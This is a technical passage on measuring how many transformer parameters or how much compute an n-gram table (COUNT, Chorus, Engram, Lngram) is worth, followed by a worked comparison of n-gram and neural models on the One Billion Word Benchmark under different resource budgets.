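The amount of structure also depends on the compute limit. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of cells after many applications of a simple rule. With little compute, the best model predicted the final row directly, and its epiplexity at first rose with compute, probably because it learned more of the rule's typical patterns. Above a certain threshold, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. This model had probably found the rule itself, which is very short and so takes less description than the patterns. A comparison of description lengths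 should therefore state the compute allowed for training and prediction.

A control experiment could test whether a network's advantage comes only from estimating n-gram statistics better. The experimenter would fit the best available count model to a corpus, use it to generate a new text of the same length, and measure the prequential code length of a network and a count model on both texts. On the generated text, the network can achieve a shorter code only by learning n-gram statistics faster. If its advantage is clearly larger on the real text, the real text has regularities that the generated text lacks. These could be grammar or facts about the world, but also simpler statistics, such as which words tend to occur in the same document.

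## Exchange rates in models that contain both

A single model can also combine an n-gram table with a transformer. Researchers measure how much larger a transformer without the table would have to be to predict equally well. If a table of short n-grams can replace many parameters, a plain transformer probably uses about that many for predictions that depend only on the last few tokens.

The backbone is the transformer without the table. A count table contains fixed counts or scores from a corpus, which the network reads but training doesn't change. A learned n-gram table, such as BigramHash in Parameter Golf, contains trained vectors.

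### Equivalent size

The equivalent size of a model with a table is the number of parameters a plain transformer needs to reach the same held-out loss. To find it, an experimenter trains plain transformers of several sizes and reads off the size at which their loss matches. This gives two ratios:

multiplier = equivalent size ÷ backbone size

parameters replaced per parameter added = (equivalent size − backbone size) ÷ parameters added

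Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, compared adding a learned n-gram table to a transformer with enlarging the transformer. A plain transformer with 47 million parameters had a loss of 3.283 nats per token, and one with 107 million had a loss of 3.126. Adding a table to the smaller model reduced its loss to 3.234, closing about 31% of the gap. By interpolation on a logarithmic scale of size, a plain transformer would need about 61 million parameters to match that loss, a multiplier of 1.29. The table and the parts connecting it to the backbone added 51 million parameters, so each added parameter replaced (61 − 47) ÷ 51 ≈ 0.27 backbone parameters.

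A fitted curve can replace the straight line between two measured sizes. The usual form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and the experimenter fits E, A, B, a and b to the measured losses. If all the models train on the same number of tokens, the last term is a constant and can be absorbed into E. Kocur's fit, with N in millions, is L = 2.453 + 2.207/N^0.254, which gives an equivalent size of 60 million instead of 61 million. Kocur also used a fit to the five smaller plain models to predict the loss of one with 550 million parameters before training it. The prediction was 2.8982, and the result was 2.8976.

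Multipliers are easier to compare across model sizes than loss reductions, because the loss curve flattens as models grow. Kocur's table lowered the loss by 0.071 nats for the smallest backbone and by 0.017 for the largest, about a quarter as much. The multipliers were 1.34 and 1.16, so the relative gain in size fell only by about half, from 34% to 16%.

If D can vary too, the curve gives an equivalent amount of compute. The experimenter estimates training operations as 6 × N × D and finds the N and D with the lowest predicted loss for each compute budget. A percentage increase in compute looks larger than the corresponding increase in size. For example, if a plain transformer's extra compute is split equally between parameters and tokens, 57% more compute allows only 25% more of each.

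### COUNT: corpus counts as an input

*The COUNT* describes a transformer that reads a count table. The method, also called COUNT, has four steps:

1. Before training, a program counts n-grams of up to six tokens in a corpus. For each sufficiently frequent history, it stores up to 32 likely next tokens with their stupid back-off scores. The largest table requires a history to occur at least 265 times.
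2. At each position in a text, the model looks up the matching histories of six different lengths and takes the eight highest-scoring next tokens for each.
3. The transformer already has an output vector for every token, which it uses to calculate that token's probability of coming next. COUNT multiplies each candidate's output vector by its score, adds up the results for each history, and averages over the histories.
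4. The model adds this average to the usual input vector for the current token, rescales the sum, and passes it to the first layer.

Suppose the corpus is *the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept*, the histories are *on the* and *the*, and only tokens that followed a history get a score for it. The longer history gives *mat* a score of 1, and the shorter one gives *cat* 2/3 and *mat* 1/3. The averaged vector is two thirds of the output vector for *mat* plus one third of the output vector for *cat*. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because the transformer still calculates the final probabilities.

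*The COUNT* tested seven backbones, from 60 million to 1.28 billion parameters, with 10, 20 and 40 training tokens per parameter. It fitted one loss curve to the plain transformers and another to those with COUNT. To match COUNT's average loss on 11 collections of text, a plain transformer would need 46 to 89% more compute, and 57% more at the largest backbone size. The gain was smaller on 74 tasks such as school questions and programming problems, scored by the bits per byte needed to predict the reference answer. A plain transformer would need 6 to 56% more compute to match COUNT on these tasks.

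COUNT also had a lower loss than two methods that mix the counts into the output probabilities. This is limited evidence against mixing, because both used a fixed weight of 0.1, whereas *Infini-gram* tuned its weights on validation text.

### Which resources COUNT matches

For the largest backbone, the comparison matches some resources almost exactly and leaves others far apart.

| | Plain transformer | With COUNT |
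|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters, without input vectors | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion |
| Training operations by the usual formula | Up to 3.9 × 10²⁰ | The same |
| Measured training speed | 100% | 93% |
| Text | Up to 51 billion tokens | The same, plus counts from about 6 trillion tokens |
| Storage, at 16 bits per weight | 2.6 GB | 800 GB |

The formula leaves out the work of looking up candidates and adding their vectors. With the slower training included, the 57% advantage falls to about 46% in training time. The formula also leaves out the one-time work of counting the corpus.

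The model with COUNT takes up about 300 times as much storage. As with any mixture, the whole table is part of the model's size, so the result is not evidence that counts store predictive information compactly. *The COUNT* argues instead that GPU memory is scarce, while the host computer's ordinary memory is cheap and often unused. Its comparison with learned n-gram tables is not evidence of compactness either. COUNT usually had the lower loss for a given number of trained parameters, but for the largest backbone the learned table took up 2.2 GB and the count table 797 GB.

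The table also covers more than 100 times as much text as the backbone trains on. A history that just meets the threshold of 265 occurrences in 6 trillion tokens would occur about twice in the backbone's 51 billion. The table can therefore give fairly reliable probabilities for histories that the backbone has hardly seen. But copied test passages are unlikely to explain the gain, because a history needs hundreds of occurrences to enter the table.

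Some of the advantage may come from the extra text and some from the extra storage. Two experiments in *The COUNT* bear on this, but neither separates them:

- **Smaller tables.** After training with the 797 GB table, the largest backbone used tables of 459, 142, 68 and 17 GB instead. Storage could shrink by more than a factor of ten before the advantage over a plain transformer disappeared. All the tables came from the same full corpus, so this experiment varied only the storage.
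- **Tables for one subject.** Replacing a quarter of the general scores with scores from a table of mathematical, biomedical or legal text lowered the average task loss in each subject, without any training. Counts from new text can therefore help, but these tables differed from the general one in subject and size as well as in the amount of text.

The missing experiment would compare two tables of equal size, one built from the full corpus and the other from only the tokens the backbone trained on. The difference between them would show how much the extra text helps, and any advantage the second table gave over a plain transformer would come from storage or the method. Part of the gain would probably remain with the second table, because *Infini-gram* found that counts from the Pile helped even networks that had trained on the Pile.

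The results don't show how COUNT's advantage changes with backbone size either, because the three smallest backbones used a 17 GB table and the four largest used the 797 GB one. At 16 bits per weight, the table is about 45 times the size of the 190-million-parameter backbone but more than 1,000 times the size of the 370-million-parameter backbone, the next one up.

*The COUNT* also did not search for the best learning rate, the size of the weight adjustments during training, separately for plain transformers and those with COUNT, but used a single formula for both. The rescaling in step 4 also lowered the text loss of the smallest plain transformers, but the main comparison omitted it from all plain transformers. This somewhat favours COUNT at the smallest sizes.

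### Chorus: a learned table with separate tuning

Kocur's study avoids most of these problems. It tests Chorus, a module designed by Stephen Chung and Wenyu Du. For each token, Chorus reads one row from each of four learned n-gram tables. The last two tokens determine the row in two of the tables, and the last three determine it in the others. Chorus also reads a row for the current token alone. A simple hash picks the rows, so unrelated n-grams share them. Chorus joins the rows into one vector, scales it depending on the context, and adds it to the backbone's input and to the attention calculations in every second layer.

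Kocur trained the tables and the backbone together on the same 1.34 billion tokens of Polish printed before 1918, so the tables got no extra text. Kocur also searched for the best learning rate at each size, separately for transformers with and without Chorus. For the models in the table below, Chorus adds about as many parameters as the backbone has.

| Backbone | Gain at a shared learning rate (nats per token) | Gain with each at its best rate | Multiplier at best rates | Parameters replaced per parameter added |
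|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.107 | 0.071 | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| 47 million | 0.077 | 0.049 | 1.29 | 0.27 |
| 107 million | 0.063 | 0.029 | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| 204 million | 0.041 | 0.023 | 1.18 | 0.17 |
| 349 million | 0.033 | 0.017 | 1.16 | 0.14 |

Separate tuning reduced the gain by 34 to 54%. The shared rate was too low for both kinds of model, but it hurt the plain transformers more. At 47 million parameters, tuning lowered the loss by 0.047 nats for the plain transformer and by only 0.019 nats for the model with Chorus.

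Most of the lost gain had come from parts of the module other than the n-grams. Kocur also trained the 47-million backbone with only those parts, which are the single-token table and the components that scale and project the vectors. They lowered the loss by 0.038 nats at the shared rate, but by only 0.012 after tuning. The n-gram rows contributed about 0.038 nats in both cases. Without separate tuning, an experimenter could easily have credited the n-grams with twice as much.

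A similar bias may affect other studies that use one training recipe for both kinds of model. According to Kocur, the Over-Tokenized Transformer, an earlier design with learned n-gram tables, matched the training loss of a 1-billion-parameter model using a 400-million-parameter one. That would be a multiplier of 2.5, but tuning each model separately might lower it. Tuning can also favour the tables. Kocur kept the tables' learning rate fixed in the main comparison, and lowering it raised the multipliers to between 1.20 and 1.36.

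Larger tables helped, but with strongly diminishing returns. With tables more than 20 times its size, the backbone of 47 million parameters had a multiplier of 1.72, and each added parameter replaced only 0.03 backbone parameters. This model had 1.07 billion parameters in total, but its loss of 3.179 nats was worse than the 3.126 nats of the plain transformer with 107 million parameters.

The exchange rate is different in bytes. Kocur found that storing the tables in 4 bits per number after training raised the loss by only 0.002 nats. With the 47-million-parameter backbone and a table of equal size, the module then takes up about 32 MB and replaces about 14 million backbone parameters, which take up 28 MB at 16 bits each, so the exchange is almost one byte for one byte. But the backbone could probably also be stored in fewer bits with little harm. If both were stored at 4 bits, the table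 would again replace far less than its own size.

With equal-size tables, Chorus trained 3 to 11% faster than a plain transformer with the same loss, although identical runs differed by up to 3%.

All these results come from one corpus of old Polish and Kocur's own version of Chorus. The tokenizer's vocabulary of only 8,000 probably favours the tables, since a larger vocabulary already turns many common sequences into single tokens. In further runs at the shared learning rate, Kocur increased the vocabulary to 64,000 with the same number of n-gram rows. The gain for the 47-million backbone fell from 0.034 to 0.024 bits per byte.

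### Engram: a table in place of experts

A learned n-gram table can also replace some of the experts (parallel blocks) in a mixture-of-experts model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, tested this with Engram, a module that looks up vectors for the last two and three tokens and adds them partway through the network. Engram uses the context the backbone has already processed to reduce the influence of vectors that don't fit.

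The comparison holds three things equal: training text, total parameters and the parameters active for each token, which largely determine the compute. It starts with a model that has only experts, removes some of them, and gives their parameters to the table. Loss was lowest when the table had 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters. In the larger of two test settings, with 9.9 billion parameters, loss fell from 1.7248 nats with only experts to 1.7109 at the best split. With about 60% in the table, loss was roughly the same as with only experts. The first parameters moved to the table therefore reduce loss more than the expert parameters they replace, while later ones reduce it less.

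Cheng and colleagues then trained models with 26.7 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens. Replacing 17 of 72 experts with a table of 5.7 billion parameters lowered validation loss from 1.634 to 1.622. Scores rose from 57.4 to 60.4 on MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge, and from 50.9 to 55.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* proposes that Engram's table reduces the processing needed in the network's first layers. Without a table, a transformer needs several layers to identify *Diana, Princess of Wales* as a person and not a country, and a lookup can do part of this in one step. In the paper's measurements, the fifth layer of the model with Engram was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the model without it.

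They also switched the table off after training. Scores fell to 29–44% of their previous level on tests of factual knowledge, but only to 81–93% on reading comprehension, so the trained model relies on the table more for factual knowledge. A model trained without a table would not necessarily lack that knowledge, since the MMLU score was only three points lower when the extra experts took the table's place.

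The main weakness of the comparison is that all runs that varied the split used the same training settings. The best split lowered loss by only 0.014 nats, while tuning removed between 0.016 and 0.037 nats of the gain in Kocur's study. The shared rate in that study was far from the best one, and Cheng and colleagues' settings may have been much better. But the size of Engram's advantage is uncertain without a separate search for each kind of model.

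#### Later tests

*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison at a smaller scale, with models of about 2 billion parameters trained on 35 billion tokens. It replaced 4 of 16 experts with a table of about 0.5 billion parameters. Averaged over five tests, Engram scored 0.79 percentage points higher than the model with only experts. This agrees with the original result, but the difference is small, and the models with tables used almost 10% more active parameters (about 40 million).

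The paper's own module, Lngram, scored another 0.62 points higher than Engram. A slightly smaller version also beat the model without a table, despite having fewer active parameters. Lngram turns the network's internal vectors into short codes, then looks up sequences of two or three codes instead of tokens. These vectors can reflect earlier context as well as the current token, so the benefit of a lookup table doesn't have to come from the statistics of the last few tokens.

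The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, used a similar table in a much larger model, with 51 billion parameters in the table and 125 billion elsewhere. Six billion parameters in total are active for each token, so the table has 30% of the inactive parameters, somewhat more than in Cheng and colleagues' best split. In smaller experiments, larger tables kept lowering the loss while task scores levelled off. With total parameters fixed, the split with the lowest loss did not have the best task scores.

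Cheng and colleagues' largest model fits this finding. It had the same experts as the 26.7-billion model with Engram but a table of 18.5 billion parameters. Its validation loss was lower, at 1.610, but its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 40.8 to 38.4. Cheng and colleagues attribute such cases to too little training. COUNT was also worth less compute on tasks than on text prediction, so an exchange rate should always be reported with the measure it is based on.

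### Why the same table looks strong and weak

Kocur's 47-million-parameter backbone with an equal-size table has 98 million parameters in total. It can perform better or worse than a plain transformer, depending on which resource is matched.

| Plain transformer with the same | Size | Loss (nats per token) | Model with Chorus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per token, within 7% | 47 million | 3.283 | Better by 0.049 |
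| Total parameters | 98 million | About 3.14, interpolated | Worse by about 0.09 |

This is because each token uses only a tiny part of the table, as in a count model. For each token, Chorus reads 1,152 of the roughly 48 million numbers in its table. Each number in the table therefore adds almost no compute but affects few predictions. The plain transformer with 98 million parameters predicts better, but it needs about twice as much compute per token as the one with 47 million.

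Engram can match the 72-expert model in both parameters and compute because most of that model's parameters are also inactive for any given token. The model sends each token to six experts, so each expert processes one token in twelve on average. An n-gram vector can be worth more than an expert parameter used that rarely and still be worth much less than a backbone weight used for every token. The results of Kocur and of Cheng and colleagues are therefore compatible.

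COUNT's advantage is larger than Chorus's even when both are measured in training operations. A plain transformer needs 46 to 89% more operations to match COUNT, but only about 9 to 23% more to match Chorus with equal-size tables. COUNT had far more text, much larger tables relative to its backbones, and no separate tuning. At 47 million parameters, Chorus's multiplier was 2.10 with its largest tables and the shared learning rate, but 1.29 with an equal-size table and after tuning. Table size and tuning could therefore explain much of the difference between the two methods, though the methods also differ in design, language and number of training tokens.

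### What falling gains suggest about larger transformers

Chorus's multiplier fell from 1.34 to 1.16 as the backbone grew. One explanation is that larger transformers already learn more of what short n-grams can predict, which leaves less for the table to add. AI agents publishing on a site called rStation also reported a falling multiplier for a similar table, from about 1.3 at 26 million parameters to 1.2 at 135 million. In *Infini-gram*, counts from the networks' own training corpus saved fewer bits per token as the networks grew.

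The larger backbones in Kocur's study also had fewer training tokens per parameter, 3.8 at 349 million parameters compared with 85 at 16 million. To check whether this caused the decline in the multiplier, Kocur compared the 107-million-parameter backbone after full training with the 47-million-parameter one after half as much training. Both had seen about 13 or 14 tokens per parameter, and the larger one still had the lower multiplier, 1.21 against 1.34. Two other pairs of sizes showed the same pattern.

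Still, the decline may partly reflect how the tables were trained. They grew with the backbone while the amount of text stayed the same, so each row was read about 40,000 times during training at the smallest size and only about 4,500 times at the largest. The decline is also less certain among the larger models. From 107 to 349 million parameters, the multiplier fell only from 1.20 to 1.16, and it can vary by a few hundredths between runs.

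The equal-size table replaced about 5 million parameters at the smallest size and 55 million at the largest, so a lower multiplier doesn't mean that the table replaces fewer parameters. The results also don't show that the gain eventually disappears. Engram still lowered the loss of a model with 26.7 billion parameters, although the alternative there was more experts rather than a larger backbone.

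Some of the remaining gain comes from repeated text. On test passages that shared no 13-token sequence with the training corpus, the multiplier was 1.10 instead of 1.16 for the largest backbone and 1.31 instead of 1.34 for the smallest. The table's advantage on new text therefore shrinks faster as the backbone grows than the main figures show.

If adding an n-gram table to a very large transformer didn't improve its predictions, that would show only that the transformer already predicts well where the table could have helped. It wouldn't prove that the transformer stores n-gram counts. The transformer might instead combine what it has learned about grammar and meaning, in which case it could also predict well after histories that the table doesn't contain.

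## One benchmark judged under every budget

The One Billion Word Benchmark allows a comparison under nearly all of these budgets, because several teams tested different models on it and published each model's size, training time and perplexity. The results date from 2013 to 2017 and serve here as a worked example, because current neural models predict text much better.

Chelba and colleagues prepared a single text for all the models. They removed duplicate sentences, which left 0.83 billion of 2.9 billion words, and replaced words that occurred fewer than three times with the unknown symbol. They also shuffled the sentences, so earlier sentences don't help a neural network predict the current one. Its lead over n-gram models would probably be larger on ordinary running text.

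Published perplexities for an unpruned Kneser–Ney 5-gram model range from 66.9 to 73.45. Williams and colleagues report 66.9, and Chelba and colleagues report 67.6. *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* (Chen, Grangier and Auli, 2015) reports 70.2, but on a test set of 8.1 million words instead of the standard 160,000. Shareghi and colleagues report 73.45, partly because they kept all rare words in the vocabulary. The range amounts to log₂(73.45 ÷ 66.9) ≈ 0.13 bits per word, so a smaller difference between models from separate papers is little evidence that one model is better.

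### Recounting a table that left out its 5-gram model

Williams and colleagues list a recurrent network with 16.4 million parameters and a perplexity of 60.8 next to a 5-gram model with 1.74 billion parameters and a perplexity of 66.9. The perplexities listed for the networks are for mixtures with that same 5-gram model, while the parameter counts are for the networks alone. The smallest network has 64,000 words, each with an input and an output vector of 128 numbers, and these vectors account for the whole count, since 64,000 × 2 × 128 ≈ 16.4 million. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a network outperforms the 5-gram model with less than 1% of the parameters.

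A mixture needs all the parameters of both its parts, so the 5-gram model's 1,740 million belong in every row.

| Network in the mixture | Parameters listed, millions | Parameters recounted, millions | Perplexity | Bits per word saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,740 | 1,740 | 66.9 | – |
| 128 units | 16.4 | 1,756 | 60.8 | 0.14 |
| 1,024 units | 132 | 1,872 | 48.9 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 units | 541 | 2,281 | 42.4 | 0.66 |

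*BlackOut* (2015), which introduces a faster way to train networks with large vocabularies, reprints these results with the 5-gram model included. Its parameter totals are 8 million higher because it counts 1,748 million for the 5-gram model.

After the recount, every mixture is larger than the 5-gram model it beats. We can still conclude from the table that the networks added something the 5-gram model lacked, and that a small network was a better addition than longer n-grams. In *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation*, going from 5-grams to 6-grams saved only 0.07 bits per word. That step probably takes more than 200 million new entries, since the 5-gram model's 1.13 billion entries average 226 million per n-gram length.

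The table can't show that a network with 16.4 million parameters, on its own, matches the 5-gram model. *BlackOut* reports a perplexity of 68.3 for a similar network used alone, with 2,048 units, a vocabulary of a million words and 4.1 billion parameters. If that network only roughly tied with the 5-gram model, the smaller one, with a sixteenth as many units, would almost certainly do worse.

Williams and colleagues write that, in their experiment on TED talks, a 128-unit network matches the 5-gram model with under 1% of the parameters. Their largest network in that experiment has 8,192 units and 886 million parameters, which implies a vocabulary of about 50,000 words. They don't say whether the 5-gram model had the same vocabulary, or whether the TED scores are also for mixtures. Their claim may be true of that experiment, but the benchmark table is not evidence for it.

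*LightRNN* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence for a similar claim. Its network, also called LightRNN, arranges the vocabulary in a grid and stores a vector for each row and column instead of each word. It has 41 million parameters and reaches a perplexity of 66 without using a 5-gram model. The parameter count excludes the grid, which needs two position numbers per word, or 1.6 million in all. LightRNN therefore stores about 43 million numbers, 2.4% of the 1.76 billion that Chelba and colleagues give for their 5-gram model. The character-level network in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* is slightly smaller. So a network can match the 5-gram model on this benchmark with about 2% of its parameters.

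Mixing LightRNN with a 5-gram model lowered perplexity to 43, although each model alone scored between 66 and 68. The two models had almost the same average loss but made very different predictions.

### The models and the verdicts

The main comparison is between the 5-gram model of Chelba and colleagues and two LSTMs from *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016), each tested on its own. Both LSTMs compute a word's input vector from its spelling. The large one stores a separate output vector for every word, and these vectors take up 820 million of its 1.04 billion parameters. The compact one computes output vectors from spelling too, which leaves 293 million parameters. At small sizes, the comparison is between LightRNN and a heavily pruned 5-gram model with Katz smoothing.

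| Model | Stored numbers | Assumed size | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser–Ney 5-gram, 1.13 billion entries | 1.76 billion | 6.67 GB | 67.6 | 6.08 |
| Pruned Katz 5-gram, 15 million entries | 0.03 billion | 0.09 GB | 127.5 | 6.99 |
| LightRNN | 0.043 billion | 0.08 GB | 66 | 6.04 |
| Compact LSTM | 0.29 billion | 0.59 GB | 39.8 | 5.31 |
| Large LSTM | 1.04 billion | 2.08 GB | 30.0 | 4.91 |

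The sizes assume 5.9 bytes per entry, the average for a quantised trie of Europarl, and 2 bytes per weight. They also assume that storing the values this way doesn't harm the predictions, which nobody tested for these models.

| Held equal | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The large LSTM wins by 1.17 bits per word | Limiting the network to four words of history |
| Parameters | The networks win | A badly designed network |
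| Bytes | The networks win | No storage format considered here |
| Training time | The network wins by the clock, the 5-gram model by machine-hours | Whether 32 GPUs running for an hour count as 1 hour or 32 |
| Description length | LightRNN wins if the sender transmits the model, and the result is open otherwise | The length of the text and the type of code |

### Equal text, parameters and bytes

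All these models trained on the same text, so we can compare their scores directly. The large LSTM scores 4.91 bits per word against 6.08 for Kneser–Ney, a lead of 1.17 bits. The compact LSTM leads Kneser–Ney by 0.76 bits. Better count models narrow the gap but don't close it. Extending Kneser–Ney to 8-grams lowers its perplexity to 62.9. The strongest count-based model in *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* also uses sequences with words left out, and adjusts its ratios of counts by gradient descent. It reaches a perplexity of 52.9 with 33 billion parameters, still 0.82 bits per word behind the large LSTM.

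In *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, an LSTM limited to four words of history, as a 5-gram model is, roughly tied with Kneser–Ney, but with its full history it reached a perplexity of 48. Much of the large LSTM's lead therefore probably comes from words further back. But the restricted LSTM was far smaller than the large one and used settings chosen for the full-history version, so a larger or separately tuned LSTM might beat Kneser–Ney even with four words.

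The large LSTM and the compact one both beat the 5-gram model with fewer parameters, storing 59% and 17% as many numbers. The large LSTM's 1.04 billion parameters are still fewer than the 5-gram model's 1.13 billion entries, even without counting the back-off weights. Among the small models, LightRNN beats the pruned Katz model by 0.95 bits, but with roughly 40% more parameters. Katz is the fairer comparison at that size because heavy pruning harms Kneser–Ney much more.

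Not every network with fewer parameters would win. The network in *BlackOut* has more than twice as many parameters as the 5-gram model and no clear advantage. Total parameters are a poor guide to a network's quality when the vocabulary is this large. Jozefowicz and colleagues trained three LSTMs with 0.82 to 0.83 billion parameters, which had perplexities of 54.1, 48.2 and 43.7. Nearly all the parameters were word vectors of the same length in each model, so widening the recurrent layer from 512 to 2,048 units hardly changed the total.

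In bytes, the result depends on the storage formats, so it helps to try the extremes:

- The 5-gram model takes 1.13 billion × 21.5 bytes ≈ 24 GB as a hash table, and 1.13 billion × 2.9 bytes ≈ 3.3 GB in the most compact format measured on Europarl.
- The large LSTM takes 4.2 GB at 32 bits per weight and 2.1 GB at 16.

If the 5-gram model uses its most compact format and the network uses 32-bit weights, the large LSTM no longer fits in the same space. The compact LSTM still fits, at 1.2 GB, and leads by 0.76 bits. At the small end, LightRNN (84 MB) again leads the pruned Katz model (89 MB) by 0.95 bits. The networks therefore lead at both sizes, whichever of these formats the count model uses.

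### Equal training time

The time needed to build the 5-gram model depends heavily on the software. Chelba and colleagues used 100 processors for 3 hours, or 300 processor-hours. Shareghi and colleagues built an index that provides Kneser–Ney models of any order in 8,164 seconds on a single core, or 2.3 core-hours. This is why Chelba and colleagues warn that training times are not necessarily comparable. A fair test should use the fastest available software for both the n-gram and neural models.

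For the LSTM with 2,048 units, Jozefowicz and colleagues report perplexity at several points during training on 32 GPUs.

| Passes over the text | Hours | GPU-hours | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 60 |
| 5 | 4 | 128 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 256 | 45 |
| 50 | 34 | 1,088 | 43.7 |

The network wins on elapsed time, because it beats the 5-gram model after an hour, before the single core has finished its index. If every GPU and every core counts separately, the 5-gram model almost certainly leads after 2.3 hours of device time, when it is finished and the network would be only about 7% of the way through its first pass. Counting a GPU and a processor core as equal favours the network, since a GPU does far more arithmetic in an hour. The network overtakes the 5-gram model at some point before 32 GPU-hours.

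The large LSTM trained for three weeks, or about 16,000 GPU-hours. Jozefowicz and colleagues made the compact LSTM by freezing the recurrent layers of a fully trained large model and replacing the output layer, so although the compact model is small, its training time has to include the large model's.

A longer time limit doesn't guarantee that the network wins. Chen, Grangier and Auli gave each of seven neural methods a week on this benchmark, and the best reached a perplexity of 85.2, compared with 70.2 for Kneser–Ney. Their networks used the previous ten words and had no recurrent layers, and the standard method had to score all 793,471 words at every step. It processed 156 million words in the week, a fifth of the training text, so the time limit also meant that it and Kneser–Ney were not trained on the same amount of text. A few months later, the LSTM in the table beat the 5-gram model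 in 32 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of a week on one GPU. During training, it compared each correct word with a sample of 8,192 others instead of the whole vocabulary. The earlier result therefore reflects those networks and training methods more than neural models in general.

### Total description length

Suppose someone wants to send a new text of the same kind, also 0.829 billion words long, to a receiver who has the vocabulary but no model. Under a two-part code, the total size of the message includes both the model and the encoded text. With the compact LSTM, the encoded text alone takes 0.829 billion × 5.31 bits ≈ 0.55 GB.

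| Model | Model, GB | Text, GB | Total, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser–Ney 5-gram | 6.67 | 0.63 | 7.30 |
| Pruned Katz 5-gram | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| LightRNN | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Compact LSTM | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Large LSTM | 2.08 | 0.51 | 2.59 |

LightRNN has the shortest total. The pruned Katz model comes second, ahead of both LSTMs, although it has by far the worst perplexity. At this length, the LSTMs' better predictions don't make up for the size of their weights.

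With a longer text, the order changes. The compact LSTM is 0.50 GB, or 4.0 billion bits, larger than LightRNN but needs 0.73 fewer bits per word, so it ranks first after 4.0 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 5.5 billion words. The large LSTM overtakes the compact one after about 29 billion. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 would roughly halve both lengths. The full Kneser–Ney model never overtakes any of the three networks, because it is larger than all of them and has a higher loss.

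A prequential code, which never sends the weights, could reverse the result. No one has published the necessary figures, but a rough estimate is possible for the count model. Each halving of the German web text used by Shareghi and colleagues added about 0.16 bits per word to their 5-gram model's loss. Averaged over all positions in a text, the portion already coded is 1.44 halvings smaller than the whole. If the German rate holds at all lengths on this benchmark, the 5-gram model's average loss is 6.08 + 1.44 × 0.16 ≈ 6.31 bits per word, for a total of 0.65 GB, which is less than any total in the table.

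The LSTM with 2,048 units finished its first pass with a perplexity of 60, or 5.91 bits per word. To beat the 5-gram model under this code, its average loss over that pass would have to be no more than 0.40 bits above that final figure. It began the pass with random weights, so its average may or may not have been low enough. The losses recorded during the pass would show whether it was.

### A form for reporting a comparison

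The five verdicts differ, so a report that a network "beats n-grams" is incomplete without the conditions of the comparison. Six items are enough to interpret a result. The example applies them to the claim that the large LSTM learned more from the benchmark than counting does.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | The LSTM learned more from this text than a count model did |
| What was held equal | 0.83 billion training words, the vocabulary and the test text |
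| Every resource left free, with its value on both sides | Stored numbers: 1.04 against 1.76 billion. Bytes: 2.1 GB at 2 bytes per weight against 6.7 GB at 5.9 bytes per entry. Training: three weeks on 32 GPUs against 3 hours on 100 processors. Prediction: about 2 billion operations per word against a few lookups. History: earlier words without a fixed limit against four words |
| Tuning effort on each side | LSTM: many sizes, designs and dropout rates. Count model: standard smoothing, with n from 5 to 8 |
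| Scores on seen and unseen histories | Not published |
| A curve over sizes | LSTMs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units: 54.1, 48.2 and 43.7. Kneser–Ney with n from 5 to 8: 67.6, 64.3, 63.2 and 62.9 |

Tuning belongs on the form because it can change a result as much as using a larger model does. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, lowered the perplexity of one LSTM with 3.3 billion parameters from 37.9 to 32.2. This is a reduction of 0.24 bits per word, more than twice what Kneser–Ney gained by moving from 5-grams to 8-grams.

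Plotting results across a range of model sizes protects against relying on one unrepresentative pair of models. The plot should also show the number of parameters outside the word vectors, since the three LSTMs in the example have almost the same total number of parameters.

The missing scores on seen and unseen histories matter most for the question of token statistics. Jozefowicz and colleagues instead grouped the test words by frequency, and found that their best LSTM beat the 5-gram model in all 25 groups, with the largest lead on rare words. On a larger news corpus, however, Chen, Grangier and Auli found that Kneser–Ney beat all but one of their neural methods on the rarest words. The exception was the method that trained fastest and so saw each rare word most often, which suggests that too little training explains at least part of the disagreement. Neither result shows how the models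 do after unfamiliar histories, because a word's frequency doesn't determine whether the history before it appeared in training.

Filling this gap would take little work. Chelba and colleagues published the probability that each of their baseline n-gram models gave to every word in ten held-out samples. Anyone with a neural network trained on the benchmark could score the same words and compare its losses with an n-gram model's, separately for seen and unseen histories.
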